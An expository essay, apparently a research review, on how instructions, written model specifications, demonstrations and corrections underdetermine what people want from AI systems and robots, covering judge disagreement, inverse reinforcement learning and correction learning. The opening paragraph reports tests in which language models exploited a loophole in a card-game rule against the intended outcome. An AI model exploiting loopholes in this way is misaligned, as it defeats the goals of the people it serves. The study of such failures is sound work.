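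These tests show that the models could exploit a loophole, but not that they were inclined to. The researchers supplied the competing goal, and a model that hands over one ring is arguably obeying one instruction at the expense of another. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

A loophole also needs a different remedy from ordinary ambiguity, because teaching the model more about what the user wants won't help if it already knows. Clearer wording can help if the model follows it. When the card-game rule allowed only one outcome, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the lower score 93% of the time and GPT-4o nearly always did.

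### Written rules with more than one reading

AI companies now give their models long written instructions about how to behave, called constitutions or model specifications. Companies also use these documents in training, when a model judges which of two responses follows a rule better. If two judging models interpret a rule differently, they will train different behaviour from the same text.

Dong and colleagues propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much its readers disagree about particular cases. If a fraction x of readers think the rule allows a case, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's score is the average over all cases. The score depends on who the readers are and which cases they see, so a rule has no fixed amount of ambiguity.

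A study by He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from a constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five language models from other developers judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge disagreed in more than 85% of them.

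One dissenter in five is a low bar for disagreement, and many of the conversations probably had little to do with humanity's benefit. But a judge also has to decide whether a conversation bears on humanity's benefit. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes between models differing on whether a principle in a fixed text applies to a case and differing on which response it favours if it does. Dong and colleagues cite the paper's finding that different models applying the same constitution agree only 73% of the time.

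*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 requests generated to set two reasonable values against each other, such as a request for a rousing story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

The team then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% in a sample where the five had disagreed strongly with each other. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Some of these cases did involve contradictions. For example, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving out risky information.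 These requirements conflict when a request could be either legitimate research or dangerous.

The three models that did the checking also disagreed with each other, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the models probably disagree less on everyday ones. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model provided one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied with the specification, because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't, because leaving out well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. Both are sensible readings of a requirement to be factual.

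### Do longer rules help?

An obvious reply is that these rules are too short and their writers should spell out what they mean. The best evidence for this is Berlin and Swanda's *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). Cisco, where they work, needs consistent labels for harmful conversations, so they replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with detailed documents containing decision procedures, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

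With the paragraphs, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the long documents, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3. The largest reduction was 57-fold, and it held on conversations not used to refine the documents.

The improvement depended on the reader being able to keep the whole document in mind. A small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, disagreed roughly ten times as often as the stronger models. Three human annotators also struggled with the long definition of non-violent crime, failing to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations in a separate test set, compared with 84 for three leading models.

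Agreement among readers doesn't show that they have found the intended meaning. He and colleagues had a program reword ambiguous rules until a model that read them in 12 different ways gave consistent answers. One rule began as a requirement that responses "discourage and oppose" torture and similar abuses, and ended as a requirement not to promote or condone them. Disagreement fell by about 90%. But a pancake recipe clearly satisfies the reworded rule and arguably fails the original, since it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewordings with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't guarantee that those judgments match the rule-maker's intent.

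In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked models to sort requirements into those a fixed procedure could check and those that need judgment. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the instructions made the models agree more, but their accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 88.8% without the additions. A language model supplied the answers counted as correct, so the exact figures deserve caution.

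Berlin and Swanda's documents did better because the extra text recorded decisions about what the categories should mean, and length itself had little to do with it. Whenever models disagreed about a case, software traced the disagreement to a passage and drafted a change, which a person accepted or rejected. Text that only sounds more definite may achieve nothing. Dong and colleagues constructed a set of policies in which simulated readers disagreed about the decisive-sounding ones but not the vague-sounding ones. When language models rated the wording directly, they ranked the policies almost exactly backwards.

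Even a long list of rulings covers only the cases that someone has considered. Some vagueness is deliberate because, as Dong and colleagues note, it lets a law adapt to technologies that lawmakers couldn't foresee. Instead of listing more cases, a rule's author can explain its purpose, and some developers now train models on documents that do this. If the user says "Keep the mug away from the laptop, because a spill would ruin it", the robot can work out that it should keep the mug away from a phone too, and that an empty mug is harmless. It still has to decide what risk of a spill is acceptable and how long a detour is worth taking to avoid one.

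## What does a demonstration leave open?

A demonstration can settle some of what an instruction leaves open. When the user guides the arm around the laptop, her path shows how long a detour she will accept and how close to the person she will let the mug pass. But it shows this for only one arrangement of the table. To carry the mug across a table arranged differently, the robot has to work out why she chose that path.

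### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

The extreme case is a reward function that gives zero to everything. Every behaviour is optimal under this function, so an algorithm that only looks for a reward function consistent with the demonstration could return it every time. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the all-zero function, but it is only a convention for picking one candidate. The user's real goal may make her path only slightly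 better than the next best.

### Moving reward along the path

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions still fit after unlimited demonstrations. They did this by listing the changes to a reward function that don't affect the behaviour it produces.

One such change is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′ with

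R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves, so the changes cancel over a whole route.

For example, suppose the arm can bring the mug to its coaster past either the laptop or the person. The user cares only about the delivery, which is worth 10 if the mug passes the person and 8 if it passes the laptop. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at the position beside the person and zero everywhere else.

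| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to person | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = +9 | 9 |
| Wait beside person | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Laptop to coaster | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Person to coaster | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The route past the laptop is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 under both functions. The route past the person is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original function and 9 + 0 = 9 under the new one. Waiting one step beside the person lowers that route's value to 8.1 under both. No demonstration could distinguish the functions, although the first describes someone who wants her coffee delivered and the second describes someone who wants the mug beside the person.

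A robot that learned the second function would still deliver the coffee, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, even if the environment's dynamics change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the inferred preferences need to be the expert's real ones if the aim is to understand her, but not if it is only to imitate her.

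Mistakes can make a demonstrator more informative. If the user always takes the best route, the robot learns that passing the person is better, but not by how much. If she chooses by the exponential rule with β at 1, she passes the person about 86% of the time when the other route is worth 7.2, and more than 99.9% of the time when it is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the states she can reach, such a demonstrator's behaviour reveals all but two kinds of change to the reward, one of which is shaping. This assumes the learner knows the rule behind her mistakes.

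### Moving reward between outcomes

The other change is *redistribution*, which affects actions with uncertain outcomes. The user chooses an action before she knows how it will turn out, so her choice depends on the average reward over the possible outcomes. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another does not change her behaviour if the average stays the same.

Suppose that carrying the mug quickly spills coffee 10% of the time. A spill is worth −10 to the user and no spill is worth 0, so carrying it quickly averages −1. It also averages −1 under a reward function that gives +8 for a spill and −2 for no spill. Carrying the mug slowly never spills coffee, but the delay subtracts 2 from the reward. Carrying it quickly is therefore better under both functions, and the user's demonstrations are the same.

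Then someone fills the mug to the brim, and the quick way now spills half the time.

| | Spills 10% of the time | Spills 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, true reward | −1 | −5 |
| Quick, redistributed reward | −1 | +3 |
| Slow, either reward | −2 | −2 |

The user would now slow down. A robot with the redistributed function would keep rushing.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When actions have different outcome probabilities in the training environment and the new one, redistributing the true reward can give those actions any set of average rewards in the new environment. The demonstrations therefore guarantee nothing about those actions. This applies to robots that learn in a simulator, because a simulator's physics never quite match the real world's.

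The theorem shows that absurd reward functions fit the data, but not that a learner would pick one. A learner that prefers simple explanations is unlikely to conclude that the user likes spills. The result also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. Redistribution is impossible if rewards can depend only on the current state and the action.

### Places the demonstrator never goes

A skilled demonstrator avoids most of the situations where a robot would need guidance. Skalse and colleagues show that if she always acts optimally, her behavior is consistent with almost any reward in the states she never visits, as long as that reward doesn't make them worth visiting.

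For example, the user never tips the mug over the laptop's keyboard. The robot can infer that she wants to avoid this, but it can't tell whether she would find it mildly annoying or disastrous. If someone bumps the arm and the mug starts to tip, none of her demonstrations show whether the robot should save the laptop if that means pouring coffee on the person.

The robot learns even less from situations that never came up. The user could have tipped the mug and didn't, which is weak evidence about what she wants. But if no child reached across the table during the demonstrations, her behaviour is no evidence about how the arm should treat children. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that rival reward functions may lead to different behaviour only in states the expert never visited. Asking her to compare possible behaviours can fill these gaps,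 but takes more mental effort from her.

### Accidental features

So far, the robot has known which state it is in and has only had to work out the reward for each state. A robot with a camera also has to work out which parts of the picture matter. Many systems do this without inferring a reward function. In *behavioural cloning*, a neural network learns to predict the expert's next action from camera and other sensor data.

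De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

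They tested this idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by letting the learner see the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Experts often repeat actions, so the previous action was a good predictor of the next one. Learners that could see it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners that couldn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings more accurately than the network that didn't, but played worse. Testing a learner on more recordings of the expert can't expose this problem, because those recordings contain the same accidental pattern.

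De Haan and colleagues found the same signs in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions.

To fix this, they trained a single network that could act on any subset of the features, and then looked for the subset that worked. They either let the network try different subsets and measured the reward, or asked the expert what she would do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. In the two control tasks, trying out subsets identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked there, but not in the Atari games. Both methods use information that the original demonstrations didn't contain.

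In the braking example, the recordings contain a little evidence against the wrong explanation, because the driver starts to brake just before the light comes on, but there are very few such moments. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with no such evidence, in which a person teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands in the same place beside a bowl.

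Suppose the cup is 20 cm to the right of the bowl in every demonstration. The robot could learn to reach for the cup, for the point 20 cm to the right of the bowl, or for the average of the two. It could also triple the cup's position and subtract twice the other point. All four rules fit every demonstration. But if someone moves the bowl 20 cm to the left and leaves the cup where it is, the second rule misses the cup by 20 cm, the third by 10 cm and the fourth by 40 cm. Dai and colleagues prove for linear models that when features are perfectly correlated like this, infinitely many solutions fit, however many demonstrations the person gives. When they had teachers put markers on the objects that mattered and describe what they were attending to, the same amount of teaching time produced more capable robots.

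Systems that infer a reward function can make the same mistake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from preferences relied on accidental features, even with many comparisons. Demonstrations intended to teach reduced the amount of data needed but didn't remove the problem.

### Means, ends and habits

A robot can identify the right feature and still misunderstand why it matters. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

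A robot that confuses a means with an end will often behave as its user does, since both value the same means, but this can depend on the rest of its reward function. In the mug example, the shaped reward treats a position beside the person as valuable. The arm still delivers the coffee only because the function also penalizes it for waiting there.

Marklund and colleagues show what can happen without such a charge, using an environment with three states. In the ordinary state, the agent earns nothing. In the second state, the means, it loses 1 for each step it spends there. The means leads to the third state, the end, which gives a large reward. The agent then returns to the ordinary state and takes a long time to get back to the means.

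Suppose the end is worth 20 and it takes 100 steps on average to get from the ordinary state to the means. A full round then lasts 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the robot has learned a reward of +1 for the means instead of −1. Under this learned reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means earns 1. The robot therefore stays there forever and never reaches the end. Under the user's true reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

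Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards can cause this error. People compare pairs of short clips, and the method assumes that they judge each clip only by the reward earned in it. If each clip is a single step and people also consider where it leads, the method learns each state's long-term value but treats it as immediate reward. Longer clips reduce the confusion but don't remove it. The theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is unpleasant but easy to stay in.

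Some behaviour serves no current goal. Perhaps the user swings the mug wide around one corner of the table because a vase used to stand there. A learner that assumes she acts almost rationally will attribute the swing to something she wants, such as distance from that corner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists other ways people depart from the standard models. For example, they are often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume they care only about the average outcome. If the user takes a long detour because she dislikes risk, such a method will overestimate how much she minds a spill.

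Learning her habits and biases from the same behaviour doesn't solve this. The paper cites 2018 impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that inferring habits and biases along with goals always allows degenerate solutions, even when the learner favours simple explanations. In one, she is perfectly rational and wants only to move exactly as she does.

### "The coffee is too hot"

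People also teach language models by demonstration when they put a few worked examples in a prompt. The model has to infer the task from the examples, with no further training. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain the letter T, to list the words with three letters, or to drop the second and third words. A second input, "I want an iced tea", would distinguish the three tasks, because the answers would be "want, tea", "tea" and "I, iced, tea", respectively.

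Honovich and colleagues found that five examples were usually enough for people to identify a task. For 23 of the 24 tasks, at least four out of five people could describe the task correctly. The tasks were simple, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers.

A task needs more examples when fewer of them distinguish it from the most similar alternative. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that the influence of wrong interpretations shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, at a rate set by the wrong interpretation that is hardest to distinguish from the right one. Suppose one example in ten distinguishes two interpretations. The probability that none of five random examples does so is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and for twenty examples it is 12%. If no example distinguishes them, the probability stays at 100% however many are given. The proof excludes this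 case by assuming that any two tasks produce different examples at least some of the time.

The same three researchers measured the effect in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026). They explain the idea with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Washington is right if the task is to name capitals, and New York if it is to name largest cities. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would point to largest cities.

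The measurements used two other tasks, which were to name the sport that a benchmark associates with a country and the person it associates with a company. For each task, the team made one pool of ten examples that fit several rules and another pool that pointed more clearly to one. They then tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same questions with examples from each pool. The larger model's accuracy was as follows:

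| Examples in the prompt | Sport, ambiguous | Sport, clear | Person, ambiguous | Person, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 71% | 94% |
| 4 | 27% | 54% | 71% | 93% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 65% | 85% |

Two clear examples were better than eight ambiguous ones in both tasks. The smaller model improved from 74% with two ambiguous examples of people to 82% with eight, but it reached 91% with two clear ones. The clear and ambiguous pools contained different countries and companies, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

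When several interpretations fit the demonstrations, a model's existing tendencies determine which one it follows. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled reviews. Every positive review was about a film and every negative one was about a restaurant. On new reviews that broke this pattern, the models mostly labelled by sentiment rather than topic. Most users would probably want that, but someone sorting reviews by topic would get the wrong labels.

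Across all tasks, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions chose the less usual feature only 30.5% of the time. Adding examples that fit only that feature raised this to 51.6%, close to an even split. Adding a short explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%.

More recent models can find surprising rules that fit the examples. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule, state it and apply it to a new grid. When the models received the grids as text, o3 at medium effort got 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

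In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude found the least common values, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

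Part of the difference may come from how the puzzles were presented. People saw coloured squares, while the models received a number for each colour, so only the models could sort colours by number. The puzzle designers regarded those numbers as arbitrary labels, but the demonstrations did not rule out solutions that relied on them.

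## What does a correction leave open?

A user can't foresee every wrong rule that a robot might infer from her demonstrations, but she can correct the robot when it acts on one. If the arm carries the mug over the laptop, she can push the arm away. Her push addresses a mistake that her earlier demonstrations may not have covered.

However, the push only shows that she prefers the new path to the one the robot was about to take. The new path may not be the best one, or even a good one. Suppose that after the push, the mug passes 20 cm from the laptop. If it had been on course to pass 5 cm away, she wanted more distance, and she might like 30 cm even better. If it had been on course to pass 60 cm away, she probably found the detour too long. A robot that treated the corrected path as a demonstration would conclude in both cases that 20 cm is about right.

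A correction is also weak evidence about anything it leaves unchanged. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a simulated user who wanted text in a style for young children. The user rewrote the system's draft about hot dogs in that style but kept its question-and-answer format, which was not part of the preference. A system that learned from the edited text could conclude that the user liked this format.

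### How a robot learns from a push

By 2021, researchers had worked out the basic methods for robots to learn from pushes. In Losey and colleagues' version, the robot updates its estimate of the goal while its arm is still moving.

A push acts at one moment, so the robot first has to estimate what the user wants for the rest of the path. It does this by bending the path it had planned:

intended path = planned path + μ · A⁻¹ · U

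Here U is the force of the push at the moment it happens and zero at all other times, μ sets how far the path bends, and A links each point on the path to its neighbours. For example, on a path of five points with fixed ends and a simple choice of A, a push that moves the middle point by 10 cm moves the points on either side by 5 cm. If A didn't link neighbouring points, only the middle one would move, leaving a spike in the path.

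The robot then adds up the features along both paths and changes its weights in proportion to the difference:

new weights = old weights + α · (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

The learning rate α controls how much one push changes the robot's weights. Suppose it is 0.5, and the user presses down on the arm because it is carrying the mug too high. Her push increases the feature for closeness to the table by 0.4. It also twists the gripper slightly, which increases the feature for tilt by 0.2. The robot therefore adds 0.2 to its weight on closeness and 0.1 to its weight on tilt, as if she wanted the mug tilted as well as lower.

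Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*, and it is common because a push on a many-jointed arm rarely changes only one feature.

After each update, the robot plans a new path from its new weights. In simulations, this took fewer pushes than bending the old path each time. Replanning also means that a robot pushed closer to one table will move closer to a second table later on. This treats the correction as applying to both tables, though the user may have meant only the first.

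Ten people tried this method on a real arm. They spent less time and force on corrections than with an arm that yielded to each push and then went back to its original plan. They rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, and the other arm 1.7. But they didn't find the learning arm any more predictable.

To reduce unintended learning, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In the example above, the weight on closeness would still rise by 0.2, while the weight on tilt would stay the same. They tested this rule with a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards herself by accident. She corrected the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when it updated every weight.

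The results with twelve real people were mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned more accurate weights by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot learned nothing about height from them. The rule also didn't significantly reduce the time people spent on corrections or the force they used.

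### Pushes the robot can't explain

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the user cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Suppose a robot tracks the mug's height above the table but not its angle, and the user turns the mug upright. Her push also moves the arm up or down a little, so the robot infers that she cares about height. In one of their examples, the robot's estimate of how much height mattered kept changing, and the arm moved unsteadily.

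Their solution was for the robot to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features it knows about. If the user wanted the mug lower, she would probably push straight down. If she pushed mostly sideways, she may have wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

β = k / (2λ · (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

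The constant k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose a push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the mug just as far. If the user pushed with 3.2 units, the squares of the two pushes differ by 1.24. If she pushed with 8 units, they differ by 55, which makes β about 44 times lower.

Earlier, a low β meant that the person often failed to choose the best option. Here it can also mean that the robot is missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and used them to estimate how likely it is that a known feature explains a push with a given β. The less likely this is, the less the robot updates from the push, and it learns nothing if it is certain that none of its features explains the push.

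In a test with twelve people, when the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method brought its behaviour closer to what participants wanted than always making the full update did. When the robot had the feature, the two approaches did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the method, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task better. This makes sense, because the method can stop a robot from learning the wrong thing but can't supply the missing feature.

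It can also fail if a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. Twelve people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, and some of their paths also stayed well away from a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it became confident that these people cared about the laptop. Demonstrations leave the same relevance ambiguity, and the robot's high confidence does not reveal it.

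### Pushes that make sense only together

Sometimes a user has to make one thing worse to fix another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The user can push only one arm at a time. When she pushes one arm towards the right place, she squeezes or stretches the bag, so she then pushes the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second will infer that she doesn't care about the bag's shape.

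Li and colleagues' robot considers the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each candidate goal, it scores the path after each push, giving more weight to recent paths, and subtracts the effort of all the pushes. It then compares the result with the best score that the same number of pushes could have achieved under that goal. A squeezed bag counts less against the true goal if no sequence of pushes could have prevented the squeezing.

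Nine people each corrected the arms five times, and the robot chose among three candidate goals. It chose correctly 82% of the time using the sequence of corrections, 53% using only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated each push as independent. In a simpler simulation with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, probably because people could fix everything by the end.

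### When people step in

These methods learn from how a person changes the robot's behaviour. Two studies from 2026 also consider when she decides to intervene. Both use an experiment in which 120 people watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into holes of matching colours. Sometimes the arm headed for the wrong hole, or slightly missed the right one. Participants could take hold of it at any time, and they made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials.

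Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (February 2026) asked in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* whether the timing of a correction helps a robot work out where the block should go. At the start of a correction, the robot knew only where the person had grasped the arm and which way she had begun to move it. Combining this information with the timing gave better estimates than either did alone, provided that the correction came in the first 90% of the planned movement. When the researchers included later corrections, adding the timing made the estimates worse. The timing didn't help at the end of a correction, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole.

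The November study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), turned 876 of these corrections into comparisons. To model how people correct, the researchers assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best possible. To model when people correct, they assumed that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until she intervened. They trained separate models on each kind of comparison and tested how well each model could infer the right location for the block and forecast the time until the person intervened.

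| What the model compared | Error in inferring the location | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| How: corrected and planned movements, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| How: corrected and planned movements, each as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| When: each moment before the correction with the next | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |

The location error measures how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The way people corrected was most useful for inferring the location, and the timing of their corrections was most useful for forecasting. But the way people corrected had this advantage only when the model compared the movements point by point. When it compared them as wholes, it did much worse than the model that used timing.

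Wang and Fitzgerald also combined the best model of each kind. The combination did well at both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better at either one than the best single model. It worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

In both studies, the goal was a place on a board. The results show that timing can reduce doubt about which hole a person means, but not that it can reveal how she would weigh a longer detour against a greater risk of a spill.

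### What silence means

If a user sometimes corrects the robot, the times when she doesn't are also evidence. Wang and colleagues cite work by Spencer and colleagues that uses the moment of intervention to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. On this view, the user approves of whatever she doesn't correct. But she may not have been watching, or she may have seen a problem and decided it wasn't worth correcting.

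Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its path has a flaw the user would dislike. If she always watches and corrects such flaws, her silence means there isn't one. If she looks away 40% of the time, her silence lowers the probability of a flaw to 29%. If she also ignores half the flaws she notices, the probability falls only to 41%, so the robot learns very little from her silence.

Losey and colleagues' model penalizes the force a person applies, so a user who follows it won't correct a flaw if the improvement isn't worth the effort of pushing. In most of their simulations, the person pushed only when the arm had strayed from her preferred path by more than a set distance. When such a person doesn't push, the path is close enough for her, but the robot can't tell how close that is unless it knows the distance.

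Real people may also wait to see what happens before they correct a robot. The 876 corrections in the November study were made in the first 90% of the planned movement, which suggests that most of the 3,585 came in the last tenth. Some participants may not have been able to tell sooner which hole the arm was heading for. Either way, a robot that took their silence as approval would have been wrong for most of the movement. The model that forecast corrections best assumed nearly the opposite, that people were growing less satisfied before they stepped in.

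In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that people tended to intervene sooner when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes made corrections it didn't need. People may therefore stay silent when a clumsy-looking robot does need correcting.

Silence is also ambiguous in typed conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from users' reactions while it works. Another model first judges whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Its instructions exclude silence, moving on without comment, sarcasm, settling for the answer, and thanks for the effort rather than the result. This discards some real approval, but it avoids training the small model on answers that users only tolerated.

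### This time or always?

People correct language models by editing a draft or commenting on it. An edit can change many features at once, and a model can learn from it in more than one way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers edits as preferences, as supervision and as rewards. A model that treats an edit as a preference learns that the new text is better than the draft, while one that treats it as supervision learns to imitate the new text, including the parts that the user never touched.

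A correction mainly leaves open how widely it applies. Suppose a user deletes the emojis from an email to her boss. She may object to emojis everywhere, only in work emails, only in emails to her boss, or only in this message.

Even when a user states the scope of a correction, a model may not keep to it. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B, a small language model, 100 comments that applied only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They measured how much better its answers followed the comment when it applied, on a scale where 1 is much better and 0 is no change. They also measured how much its answers changed in the same respect when the comment didn't apply, where 0 is ideal.

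| Method | Improvement where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Put the comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Also have the model reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Train on answers revised to follow the comment | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the comment was in the prompt, the model often followed it where it was irrelevant, despite instructions not to. Reasoning about relevance reduced this overgeneralization, but it also made the model follow the comment less often when it should have.

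C3PO gives the model examples of where a comment applies and where it doesn't. GPT-4 writes some requests to which the comment applies and others that only look related. If the comment is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, one request that only looks related is whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The training then favours revised answers to the requests where the comment applies, while keeping the original answers to those that only look related and to a set of unrelated requests.

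The results come from a small, old model, so current models may follow such limits better. The method also leaves some of the ambiguity unresolved. If a user just says "No emojis", GPT-4 has to guess which requests she means, and training then builds that guess into the model.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding how widely a correction should apply. The system splits a user's comment into parts and checks, for each part, whether an answer could fully satisfy the original request without it. If it couldn't, that part is a "Fix", and the model learns it as default behaviour. If it could, the part is a "Spec", a refinement that may suit only some requests. Anything too vague to learn from, or unrelated to the original request, is "Null". In the paper's example, correcting a fact and keeping to a length limit are Fixes, adding a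 kitchen analogy is a Spec, and an unrelated request for a poem is Null.

The system trains one component on the Fixes to write an answer and another on the Specs to decide whether that answer needs refinement. It performed well on two benchmarks for learning from feedback.

The test works best when the original request makes clear what a good answer must contain. An email with emojis is still an email, so deleting them would probably count as a Spec. This stops the model from removing emojis everywhere, but the second component still has to determine which later emails the correction covers. The language model being trained also does the sorting, so if it misinterprets a comment, the training can preserve the mistake.

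A system can also wait for the user to repeat a correction. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests reusable pieces of text for prompts. If a user keeps rewriting a preference in the same way, the system saves her version and favours it in similar situations. If she often rejects a suggestion in one kind of situation, the system makes it less prominent there. Repeated edits are better evidence of how widely a correction applies than a single edit, but the user has to make the same correction several times, and the system has to decide which situations are similar.

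Applying corrections too narrowly also causes avoidable errors. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned simulated expert corrections on 299 questions into reusable rules. On 1,201 other questions, the share of calculated values that were correct rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. To check that the system hadn't just memorised answers, the researchers repeated the test with corrections from only half of the clinical trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. If the system had treated each correction as a one-off, it would have gained nothing on these questions. But a rule for calculating a medical result is supposed to apply everywhere, unlike many personal preferences.

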